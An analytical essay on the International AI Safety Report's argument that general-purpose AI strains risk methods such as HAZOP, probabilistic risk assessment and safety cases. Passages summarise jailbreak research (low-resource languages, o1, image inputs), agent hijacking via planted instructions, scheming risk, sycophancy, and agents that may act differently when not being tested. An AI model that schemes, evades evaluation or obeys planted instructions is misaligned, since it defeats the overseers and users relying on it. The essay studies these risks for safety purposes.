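# The International AI Safety Report's argument that general-purpose AI strains established risk management

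## The interim report of May 2024 and the methods it measured AI against

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how developers might limit that harm. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support the project in November 2023. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it as chair. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The full report followed in January 2025. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

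The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out the interim report's mandate, which was to synthesize existing research without making policy or regulatory recommendations. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio gives the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as the inspiration and notes that the text leaves out policy advice "as requested". The report therefore describes how numerical risk limits and other regulatory tools work without telling governments to adopt them.

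Engineers have long made dangerous technology acceptably safe by following a routine that starts from a specific machine with a specific job. The interim report argues that this routine is hard to apply to AI that people can use for almost anything.

### The kind of AI at issue

The interim report is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. A "model" here is the trained mathematical core (GPT-4), and a "system" is the product around it (ChatGPT). Software that handles many tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, qualifies as general-purpose. Narrow AI does only one task or a few very similar ones. Artificial general intelligence is a much more demanding concept, a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on nearly all cognitive tasks.

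The report's definition of a general-purpose AI system also includes systems that run on a specialised model derived from a general one. If a company fine-tunes GPT-4 (trains it further on a small set of chosen examples) to sort insurance claims and sells it only for that purpose, the product still counts as "general-purpose AI", although its use is about as definite as a spam filter's. The argument from breadth applies in full to the underlying models and to open-ended products such as chatbots, but much less to the claims sorter.

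### The established method

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is an event or activity that could cause harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Industries divide up risk management in different ways, but they do the work in roughly the same order.

It begins by fixing the system and its intended use, such as a particular plant making a particular chemical at set pressures with a given staff. The next step is to list the hazards. One common technique for this is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines as a structured, systematic examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or hinder efficient operation. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and applies guide words to each quantity, such as *no* flow in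 a pipe, *more* pressure in a vessel, or *reverse* flow through a valve. For each deviation, the team works out possible causes and consequences and checks what would stop it. A deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, so the exercise only works if they had a specific intention for how the system should operate.

Then the analysts estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The nuclear industry does this with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts take an event that could start an accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard in turn fails. With invented figures: a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the backup cooling then fails one time in 100, and in one of ten such cases the containment building leaks. This chain of events produces a release at a yearly rate of

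1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

and the sum over all the chains anyone has identified is the estimate for the plant. The inputs come from physics and from the records of similar pipes and pumps doing similar work.

The analysts then compare the estimate with a limit. A footnote in the PDF edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), gives the example of nuclear operators, who must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. The footnote omits the unit of time and probably overstates the rule. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but an earlier paper from the commission, NRC (1998), gives the figure as one in a million per reactor-year for a *large* release and describes it as a guideline proposed "for further study". Another NRC paper says the US safety goals are meant for generic use, not for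 specific licensing decisions. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites a second nuclear figure, an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Whatever their exact legal force, such numbers have the advantage the interim report sought, because a publicly accountable body states how much risk is acceptable and outside experts can check an estimate against that limit.

If the estimated risk is too high, engineers remove the hazard or, where they cannot, make the harm less likely or less severe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a nuclear plant that cannot do without a harmful chemical and so gives protective equipment to the staff who handle it. Regulators, developers and users then have to decide how much of the remaining risk, called residual risk, they will tolerate. The paper finds this pattern in AI already. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research argued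 that a training method could cut the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk. The last step is to monitor the plant through inspections and incident reports, and to repeat the analysis whenever the plant changes.

In aviation, medical devices and defence software, developers have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The developer carries the burden of proof and must identify the hazards, model how each could lead to harm and evaluate the safeguards. The regulator needs enough expertise to judge the argument. Safety cases have failed before. DSIT's interim report warns that they often cover only some of the risks and cites, among other sources, the official review of the loss of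 an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. One remedy the report mentions is a rival "risk case", in which a team of outside experts tries to show how the system could do harm.

All of these steps depend on knowing how the system will be used. Without that knowledge, a HAZOP team has no design intent to vary, and analysts cannot say how often a dangerous situation will arise or who will be exposed to it. A limit is hard to set, because an error rate that is acceptable for holiday suggestions would be unacceptable for drug doses. Engineers have no context to state in the safety case, and the people monitoring the system have trouble telling abnormal behaviour from unusual but legitimate use. One technique in the interim report's list, "safety of the intended function", requires engineers to show that a system is safe when it operates as intended, which presumes that someone has defined the intended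 operation. Engineers can still list hazards and test for them, but they have no grounds for thinking that the list is complete or that the cases they tested represent the rest.

### The argument from breadth

The interim report lists seven technical "risk factors", conditions that each make several risks more likely or more severe. The first is the wide range of uses for general-purpose AI. The others are developers' poor understanding of how their models work inside, systems that act on unintended goals, the speed at which a fault can reach a huge number of users, immature assessment methods, the failure to prevent even overtly harmful behaviour, and growing autonomy. The report numbers the factors but does not rank them.

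The interim report argues that the breadth of general-purpose AI makes it hard to test. How safe a system is depends on the context in which people use it, and its outputs are often open-ended, such as free conversation or computer code. It is therefore "not tractable to exhaustively evaluate all possible downstream use cases", meaning that the task could not be done with a realistic amount of time and money. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to test.

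On its own this proves little, because engineers don't test an aircraft in every wind and at every weight either. They test chosen points and rely on aerodynamics for what lies between them. The second factor on the list therefore matters as much as the first, breadth. Developers train general-purpose models instead of designing them part by part, so the models come without blueprints. The interim report compares scientists' understanding of them to that of brains or cells, as opposed to aeroplanes or power plants. Without a theory to connect one situation with the next, a passed test is weak evidence about similar situations. For example, the interim report says some researchers found chatbots more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were scarce in their training data. A tester working in English would have had little reason to expect this. If interpretability research,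 the study of what happens inside models, supplied the missing theory, breadth would be a much smaller problem.

The chapter on risk management uses the term "risk surface" for all the ways a technology can cause harm by accident or misuse. The interim report expects more general technologies to have larger risk surfaces, since developers can fine-tune a general-purpose model for many fields and many kinds of people will use it. A larger risk surface means more routes to harm, but a narrow system with one very dangerous job could still carry more total risk.

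The interim report illustrates the difficulty of measurement by contrasting a spam filter with a chatbot. An important risk with a spam filter is the false positive, a genuine message that ends up in the junk folder. An email provider can label a sample of 10,000 messages by hand and count the mistakes, and the error rate will carry over to next month's mail as long as that mail resembles the sample. Toxic language from a general-purpose model is much harder to assess because people disagree about what is toxic, and because whether an output is toxic depends on the prompt and on what the user is trying to do. A string of slurs is abuse in one conversation but useful in another, where a moderator wants examples for training new staff.

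The contrast is less clean than it looks. Disagreement about what is toxic has nothing to do with breadth, and it would trouble a filter built for a single web forum just as much. Only the dependence on context supports the argument. But that part is sound, and a formula shows why, although the interim report contains none:

overall rate of harm = sum over all contexts of (share of use in that context × rate of harm in that context)

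The sample of mail supplies both quantities for the spam filter. Tests on a chatbot supply only the second, and only for the contexts the testers thought of. The first depends on what millions of people do with the product after its release.

Red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, supplies even less. A red team can establish that a certain output is possible but, as DSIT's interim report points out, not how often it will occur in actual use or how much harm it would do. A risk estimate needs both, and red-teaming leaves them to judgement. A red team can also miss problems. Developers red-teamed the leading chatbots before release but still appear to have missed "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions. Researchers began to study these after ordinary users had found some.

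The same chapter describes other obstacles that have less to do with breadth. Estimating the risk of misuse requires knowledge of attackers' skills, resources and motives. Bias and misinformation may be impossible to quantify, in which case they cannot be compared with a numerical limit like the nuclear one. Developers also could not rule out any *specific* overtly harmful behaviour across foreseeable situations, including jailbreak attempts. This last problem is in some ways more serious than the one of breadth, because it remains even when the hazard is known.

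### How far the writers took it

The interim report describes research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and acknowledges that its writers disagree on questions major and minor. It calls tests on chosen inputs, or "spot checks", "helpful and necessary", but says they do not give quantitative guarantees. The report argues that even a risk estimate too uncertain to rely on can inform a high-stakes decision and bring its assumptions into the open. Many risk management tools from other industries are not directly applicable to highly capable models or lack good studies of how well they work there, and efforts to extend existing guidelines were under way. The report does not claim that managing the risks is impossible.

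One of the report's remedies, which follows from its argument, is to limit a system's capabilities to a specific use case. This can reduce the risks from unforeseen failures and from misuse. Once the use is known, most of the older risk management methods can be applied again. This is possible for the insurer's claims sorter, but not for a chatbot sold as an assistant for everything.

Some developers had begun to work around not knowing how a model will be used by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger agreed safeguards once a model reaches them. Testers can then measure what the model can do without guessing how people will use it. DSIT's interim report credits these thresholds as observable in advance, but leaves open whether keeping to them holds risk at an acceptable level.

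The interim report calls defence in depth the practical course because no single method offers even a partial guarantee. This approach combines several independent safeguards so that one can fail without harm following. Multiplying failure rates, as in nuclear analysis, shows the benefit. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, together they let through one in a thousand. Independence is hard to achieve with AI, because wording that gets past a model's own safety training may also get past a filter built on a similar model, in which case the filter adds very little protection.

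## The full report of January 2025 and its evidence

The UK government published the full version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It lists 96 contributing experts, which the government's web page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounds up to 100. Its subject is still general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines in the same way. The 2025 report discusses breadth in only one paragraph. The rest of the argument is spread across the executive summary, the overview of risk management and the section on risk assessment.

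### The argument in steps

Put together, these passages of the *International AI Safety Report* give roughly the following argument:

1. People use general-purpose AI for an unusually broad range of tasks, many of which nobody anticipated. A single system may give medical advice, look for weaknesses in computer code and generate photos.
2. The risk from a given fault depends on the use. Accuracy is critical in healthcare but not in creative writing.
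3. Nobody can therefore list all the hazards before release, because an unforeseen use may bring an unforeseen hazard.
4. Tests cannot cover every relevant context either, and a laboratory cannot reproduce a system's diffuse effects on the world.
5. A test score therefore yields a reliable estimate of risk only if the assessors make strong assumptions about how people will use the system, and such assumptions are hard to justify.

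The International AI Safety Report concludes that the breadth of general-purpose AI "complicates safety assurance" and that testing a model is a necessary first step but not sufficient. It adds that risk management has also been very hard in many other fields.

Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because assessors can describe hazards at different levels of detail. "The system makes things up" covers every invented fact in every use, and a list of such broad categories might well be complete. Scholars have drawn up several lists of this kind. But nobody can put a probability and a severity on false information in general. The full report gives a more specific example, a chatbot that invents a polling place when a voter asks where to go. An assessor can estimate how often that happens and how much harm it does, but the number of hazards at this level of detail grows with the number of uses.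 In practice, then, assessors probably can't make a complete list of hazards specific enough to quantify.

The list also goes out of date. Fine-tuning can make a model much more capable in one field without the expense of training it again. A hazard that assessors rightly dismissed may become real months later, so the full report suggests updating assessments regularly.

### From test scores to a risk figure

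Step 5 rests on some arithmetic that the writers leave out. With severity added to the earlier formula for the overall rate of harm, it becomes:

total risk = sum over all uses of (share of use × chance of harm in that use × severity of that harm)

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures something close to the chance of harm, but not the share of each kind of use or the severity of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong on both story writing and drug doses, and that a wrong dose does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong plot detail. If questions about doses make up 0.1% of use, the total risk is about 0.04, counting a wrong plot detail as 1. If their share rises to 1%, the total risk is about 0.22, or 5.5 times as high, even though the test scores are unchanged.

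Testers could avoid this problem if they could draw their test cases at random from real use. Suppose they run 30,000 such cases, all independent, and see no failures (the figures are again invented). If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^30,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/30,000, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about 1 in 10,000 uses.

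Now suppose that 1% of real use lies outside anything the testers sampled. The clean run provides no information about that 1%, where the failure rate could be as high as 100%. The upper bound becomes

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

which is about a hundred times worse. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help, since even an endless clean run would leave the bound at 1 in 100.

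This worst case assumes that the system fails every time in the untested 1%, which is rarely plausible. If the system instead failed there once in 1,000 uses, ten times the bound for tested use, the overall bound would be about 1 in 9,200, close to the original. The result therefore depends heavily on what testers may assume about uses they haven't tried, and AI developers lack a theory to justify such an assumption. The bound also gives every failure equal weight, although a rare use may be a dangerous one, as with the drug doses.

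The *International AI Safety Report* describes four layers of assessment, each of which supplies different parts of the formula. Model testing gives the chance of failure on chosen tasks. Red-teaming shows that certain failures are possible. Field testing examines a system under real-world conditions, so it can also show what people use it for. One variant, the human uplift study, measures how much better people perform a task, such as a cyberattack, with the AI than without it. Long-term impact assessment tracks effects on people, organisations and society, though AI's effect on something like employment is hard to separate from other influences.

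The International AI Safety Report calls the four layers necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still have to establish whether each layer measures what it should and gives consistent results, and how to combine the findings. The result of a red-teaming exercise, for example, can depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack. The report suggests learning from drug trials, which test a drug in steadily more realistic conditions before it goes on sale. Releasing a chatbot in stages would work similarly. The first users would show the developer some of what people do with it, which would reduce the share of uses left untested, but some would remain because later users will differ from early ones.

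### Weighing the examples

Much of the full report's evidence concerns problems other than breadth. One way to separate them is to imagine the developer selling the same model for one fixed job. Breadth is at least part of the cause of any problem that would disappear, while a problem that would remain is more likely caused by the developers' poor understanding of the model (its opacity), deliberate attack, or haste.

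The main example in the passage on breadth is language. People speak thousands of languages, and assuring safety in all of them is very hard. The problem does come from breadth, since a product sold only in Danish would avoid it, but it is a fairly mild case because languages, unlike uses, come in a known list, and a developer can count how many requests arrive in each. The difficulty is the amount of testing, since 100 languages and 1,000 kinds of task make 100,000 combinations. Some of the gap in testing also comes from neglect. The full report mentions evaluations that use only English and a Western cultural context even though the model may be meant for speakers of many languages.

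*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) provided evidence that a model can behave differently from one language to another, which a count of languages does not establish. The researchers translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and, in some of these, got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly half the time, compared with less than 1% in English. The full report cites this work under the persistence of harmful behaviour instead of breadth, as a case of safety training that fails to carry over to new situations. It fits better there because breadth accounts only for the neglected languages. Developers could not predict how the training would carry over because the model is opaque, and the researchers were acting as attackers when they exploited the gap.

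The finding is also dated. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. For tasks that mentioned particular institutions or places, they also varied the setting between the United States and South Korea. The models gave less help with these harmful tasks in Korean, partly because of the jailbreak wording around the requests. Without that wording, closed-source models still gave slightly less help in Korean, but open-source models gave more.

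Korean is not a low-resource language, so this doesn't show what happens in Zulu. But Lee and colleagues also point to work in which some leading systems responded harmfully more often in English than in lower-resource languages. According to that work, part of the reversal occurs because weaker models lack the ability to help in those languages, which can make them look safe. In the GPT-4 experiment, too, attacks in Hmong and Guarani succeeded less often because more of the replies were unclear.

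The Korean results support the argument from breadth better than the count of languages does. For some models, moving the scenario to Korea partly cancelled the effect of the Korean language, so a test that only translated the American scenario would have been misleading. On two other Korean benchmarks, which used different kinds of prompts, local content made attacks more successful. These measurements are evidence that a model's behaviour in one combination of language and setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that existing multilingual benchmarks treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying. Even if the gap in refusals closed, those benchmarks would miss other faults, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

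The invented polling place illustrates step 2. The model has the same tendency to make things up whether the user wants a pub quiz or a place to vote, but in the second case someone may lose their vote. If the model's only job were to give election information, the developer would put this hazard at the top of its list and testers could check answers against the official register, but the model might still invent an address. The hazard exists because the model is unreliable, and assessors might overlook it because the model has so many uses.

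The *International AI Safety Report* also observes that a language model can pass the bar exam without being able to write effective legal briefs. This is mainly a point about choosing the right test. An exam would also be a poor test of a product that only wrote briefs, but its developer could have lawyers grade a sample of them. A developer whose model has to serve every profession is more likely to rely on exams, so the model's breadth is part of the problem. The works cited here are about ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't show how well current models write briefs, but the warning against treating an exam as evidence about other work applies to any model.

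The case of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, has much less to do with breadth. Users found ways round its safety training within days of its release, and researchers publicised a reliable method three weeks after it. The full report uses this to illustrate the "evaluation gap", the difference between what safety tests show and how a system behaves in real use. But the hazard was well known, and people were deliberately looking for the weakness. Haste may also have contributed. Companies sometimes gave outside evaluators only several days with a new model, and one of the report's two references for this is also its reference for o1. Attackers would have less to gain from a fixed-purpose product built on o1, but they could still try to subvert it.

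### The citations for breadth

The passage on breadth has only three references, and they are weaker than the claims they accompany. One claim is that systems able to process several types of data, such as text, images and audio, had become increasingly common since May 2024. This is true, but the reference is Liang, Zadeh and Morency's *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey first posted well before May 2024, so it can't be evidence of what happened since then.

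The International AI Safety Report then says that these extra types of data greatly expand the set of contexts in which a system might behave harmfully. This is reasonable, since a user can now combine any question with any photograph. The paper it cites, *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), covers deliberate attacks on models that handle images, not ordinary use.

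The remaining claim, which is new since the interim report, is that general-purpose systems have so many uses that a company could respond to a rule about one use by redirecting the system to another or finding a legal workaround. The full report compares this to financial markets and cites Thiemann and Lepoutre's *Stitched on the Edge* (2017), which studies asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt secured on other loans, in France, Germany and the Netherlands from 1999 to 2009. Firms in all three countries designed products to evade regulation, but the markets developed differently depending on whether and how regulators took part in the groups that worked out what compliance meant. The analogy is useful, and less gloomy than the full report makes it sound, but the study contains no evidence about AI companies.

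None of these works measures how a wider range of uses affects the reliability of a safety test. The claim about breadth is mostly a deduction, which is sound as far as it goes, since testers can't try every prompt. But reasoning alone can't establish the size of the untested share or the rate of failure within it. In the worked example, the failure rate in the untested 1% made the difference between a bound of 1 in 99 and one of 1 in 9,200.

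Elsewhere the full report does cite measurements, such as those showing that small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change benchmark results. This sensitivity makes it riskier to generalise from tested cases to untested ones, but it is a symptom of opacity and would also affect a narrow product built on the same model.

### What changed after May 2024

DSIT's interim report listed seven technical risk factors, with breadth first and growing autonomy last. The full report lists six, because it merges unintended goals with the failure to prevent overtly harmful behaviour. It puts AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human involvement, first and breadth second. Agents had improved quickly since the interim report, with the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rising from 26% to 42%. But the executive summary still lists breadth first and agents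 third, so the new order probably reflects more worry about agents rather than less about breadth.

Agents also make the testing problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who argue that testing may be unable to assure the safety of advanced agents that can make long-term plans and tell a test from real use. Such an agent may behave differently when it is not being tested, so even the tested 99% in the worked example is in doubt.

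The full report describes older methods more positively than the interim report, which said there were no well-established risk management practices for general-purpose AI. According to the full report, traditional practices such as audits and safety cases "provide a foundation", but developers must adapt them to AI's rapid change, broad use and complex interactions. It lists 26 practices, from risk registers to whistleblower protection, and recommends system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. Some of the argument's critics come from this discipline. The change from the interim report is partly in tone, since that report had already named many of these tools. The full report also acknowledges that most risk management efforts are not yet validated, standardised or widely used.

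The full report makes the argument better than the interim report did, because it says that a chatbot's testers lack knowledge of the patterns of use, which a developer can try to collect. The interim report contrasted a chatbot with a spam filter but left the reader to work out what the testers were missing.

### The analysis that developers skip

The section on risk assessment weakens the argument that the breadth of general-purpose AI strains risk management, because it attributes part of the problem to how developers work. Engineers in other industries analyse risks before they finish designing a product. The *International AI Safety Report* says AI developers often skip this stage. They build the model, test it and then try to turn the results into estimates of risk. The report calls this a culture of "build-then-test" and warns that it can lead to major omissions.

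This is a fault in how developers work, because they can start an analysis before training even though the breadth of general-purpose AI makes it harder to complete. They can ask which data to leave out, which uses to forbid and which groups are most likely to rely on the product. The full report attributes some of the neglect to competition, since a company that takes longer over safety may lose the market to a faster rival.

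If developers seldom attempt the analysis, it is also harder to tell how much of the trouble is due to breadth, because nobody may have looked for the hazards they missed, even if those hazards were foreseeable. The full report says that researchers have begun to adapt hazard analysis and safety cases to AI, but of the four works it cites for this, two concern treating sepsis and one concerns detecting wildfires by satellite. These are fixed tasks, where one would expect the older methods to work. The fourth reviews techniques from other industries that companies building very general AI might borrow.

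By January 2025, there was little evidence of how much a serious prospective analysis of a general-purpose system would catch. It would surely miss some things, but a team that asked before an election year what people were likely to look up would probably have thought of polling places.

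## Objections from safety engineers and others

Safety engineers have practised prospective analysis since about 1950, when space flight and some military projects required it. AI developers often skip this kind of analysis. Several safety engineers think their discipline can contribute more to general-purpose AI than the International AI Safety Report acknowledges, and one thinks the report draws too weak a conclusion from the technology's breadth.

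Few commentators directly addressed the claim about breadth. Okolo (2024), a contributor to the interim report, concentrated in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* on bias and on the gap between countries that build AI and countries that don't. The title of the Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* makes a stronger claim than the interim report's "not yet settled science". Most of the useful objections come from people working on related questions, such as how to analyse hazards or whom to regulate.

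### Safety as a property of whole systems

The most direct response came from Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI in public services, energy and healthcare at Delft University of Technology. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) replied to the full report a week after its publication. Dobbe agrees that general-purpose AI has an unusually broad range of uses and that this makes its risks harder to reduce, but disagrees with the report about what follows from this.

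Dobbe starts from the system safety tenet that nobody can tell whether a component is safe without examining everything it works with, including the people who use it and the rules they follow. The full report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or a content filter, and leaves out the users. It defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that such narrow definitions lead people to overlook some remedies. Someone who sees the system as a model plus a filter will try to improve the filter, and may never consider training the staff, changing a work procedure or banning a use.

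Dobbe also accuses the report of confusing safety with reliability, a mistake that Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, has long warned against. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast for pilots can be wrong without endangering anyone, because the crew can update it with live measurements and has trained for sudden changes. The glossary supports the accusation better than the report's statement that no current method can "reliably prevent" unsafe actions, which Dobbe quotes as evidence. The word "reliably" there describes how well the methods work, and a system safety engineer could have written the same sentence.

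Dobbe connects this to breadth through what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits the bridges an engineer can design. Software has no such physical limits, so its makers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they tend to patch the program instead of redesigning it. The remaining limit is how much people can understand. Leveson argues that the most serious problems arise when nobody understands what the software should and should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case because it is so opaque. Building products on another company's model adds another difficulty, because the model's makers are then further from the people who know the hospital or power grid where it will run.

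Dobbe concludes in a heading that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but the text under it is more cautious. Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and suggests that simpler models, or other solutions that engineers can analyse, may be more logical in many safety-critical settings.

The *International AI Safety Report* had already accepted much of this. It recommends system safety, and its overview of risk management states that accidents may have more complex causes than a failed component or a chain of failures. It also criticizes current evaluations for looking mostly at the model and "glossing over" the design of the surrounding system, its use and its audience. Dobbe acknowledges the recommendation but points out that the executive summary omits it. The complaint is fair, since many officials will read only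 the summary.

The weather forecast also counts against the word "oxymoron". If a safe system can contain an unreliable forecast, it can also contain an unreliable language model, provided that something else in the system catches the errors. Dobbe's premises rule out a model that is safe regardless of its surroundings, which is close to the report's claim that breadth complicates assurance. Dobbe's advice to use narrower tools for safety-critical work is stronger. A hospital buying software to calculate doses can follow that advice, but it doesn't help a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a dose, because nobody responsible for the patient's safety chose the chatbot for that job.

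### Carrying the older methods over

Other engineers think the established methods will work if analysts apply them to a specific product in a specific setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), University of York safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli distinguish "downstream" safety, the traditional assessment of a product in the setting where people will use it, from "upstream" safety, the testing of general models for dangerous abilities. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it must limit its force around frail people, while in a factory the main need may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. John McDermid also contributed to the full report.

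Their experience shows that engineers had trouble analysing products with many possible uses before general-purpose AI existed. A safety standard for cars allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle only, or in some mixture of the two. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor had positions, so it will be much harder to analyse.

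McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream testers give downstream engineers a list of "deviation classes", general ways in which AI goes wrong. One such class is a change in conditions between training and use. An engineer assessing a self-driving car developed for France but used in Germany would ask, for example, whether German road signs look the same and mean the same. This would extend the guide words of HAZOP to general-purpose AI. They call the idea speculative, since "deviation" works for conventional systems only because their tight scope lets people say what the system is deviating from. They also say that classical analysis, which people do largely by hand, is intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI, so much of the work would need automation. They conclude that downstream safety is still relevant but has to keep adapting, and the full report says much the same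 about traditional practices.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried an established method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on real projects. STPA, which Leveson developed with John Thomas, looks for inadequate control as well as broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a boundary around the activities that someone can control. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For each control action, they ask whether taking it, omitting it or taking it at the wrong time would be dangerous, and work out how that could happen.

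The three projects were a linear model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm in Canada that sets insulin doses for an artificial pancreas, and text-to-image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos. For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. Rismani and colleagues found that they could apply STPA to all three projects after adapting its steps. They had to add a type of scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do and its safeguards become inadequate. The sepsis project shows the advantage of STPA over testing a model alone. An audit might find the model's accuracy acceptable, yet a clinician who trusts it too much or misreads an alarm could still misdiagnose a baby.

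Only the image generator tests the claim about breadth, because the other two systems have fixed jobs. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to say whether anyone could control a given hazard. They therefore drew it around the creation and publication of one specific output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people could control the hazards through the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. So the analysts dealt with breadth by choosing one use. The parts of the analysis that cover data collection and model development would also apply to other uses, which saves work, but someone would have to repeat the last part for fake news photographs, medical illustrations and every other use. The lead author checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which makes it easier to catch a mistaken entry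 than a missing one.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for assessing a general-purpose system without first choosing a use. Nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, as nuclear analysts do with a plant, so assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions open to it. For each aspect, they look for paths to harm in society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each of which may span an order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

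This approach replaces a list of uses, which nobody can finish, with a list of aspects, which assessors can. It still only samples the hazards attached to each aspect, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that no current method can give complete guarantees of safety. Broad bands also make it hard to compare an estimate with a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harm requires three steps in a row, and that assessors can place the probability of each step, given the one before, only between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The probability of the whole chain then lies between

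(1/100)³ = 1 in 1,000,000 and (1/10)³ = 1 in 1,000

This system might barely meet a limit of one in a million, or it might exceed it by a factor of a thousand. The exercise would still help a developer decide which risks to work on, and a critic could challenge a particular assumption.

### Judging safety where people apply the AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who both contributed to the full report, had argued before the interim version appeared that testers were wrong to look for safety in the model itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they hold that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no meaning until someone specifies a context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the model isn't given, so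 the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They would put most defences against misuse where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison suggests treating AI like other general-purpose technologies and making rules for banking or medicine instead of for the tool itself. The phishing problem also adds to the argument from breadth, because even a complete list of uses wouldn't give the model the context it lacks at the moment of use.

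Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in several ways. Some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, is harmful however it is used, and they want models to refuse to produce it. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They also set aside harm from people relying on false output, such as flawed legal or medical advice, and agree that studying models makes sense there. As another example, they cite an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of their points but argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

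Rules for each application work best when there is an identifiable operator and a regulator who knows the field. If a shipping company uses AI to plan voyages, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess that use. But McDermid and colleagues point out that such an agency has neither the legal power nor the capacity to deal with risks outside its field. They suggest that national AI regulators oversee direct uses of general models, such as attempts to influence elections, and failures that cross sectors. One of their examples is the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at once.

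Misuse is harder to fit into this scheme because the attacker decides how to use the model. A scammer who downloads a model, for example, will not write a safety case for it. Defences at the receiving end of an attack still help, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society and that no legal tool exists to make developers bear their share.

Agents cause a different problem because a single agent might read someone's email, write a program and order goods in one session, passing through settings that different authorities oversee. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that attackers can hijack an agent by leaving instructions where it will find them, which gives some control to a person who is neither its developer nor its user. The report also cites research in which chat systems that refused harmful requests still behaved harmfully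 when researchers ran them as agents. This finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model's safety depended on the setting. It also weakens the case for relying on the operator of each application, because an agent's operator may control much less of the setting than a hospital or a shipping company does.

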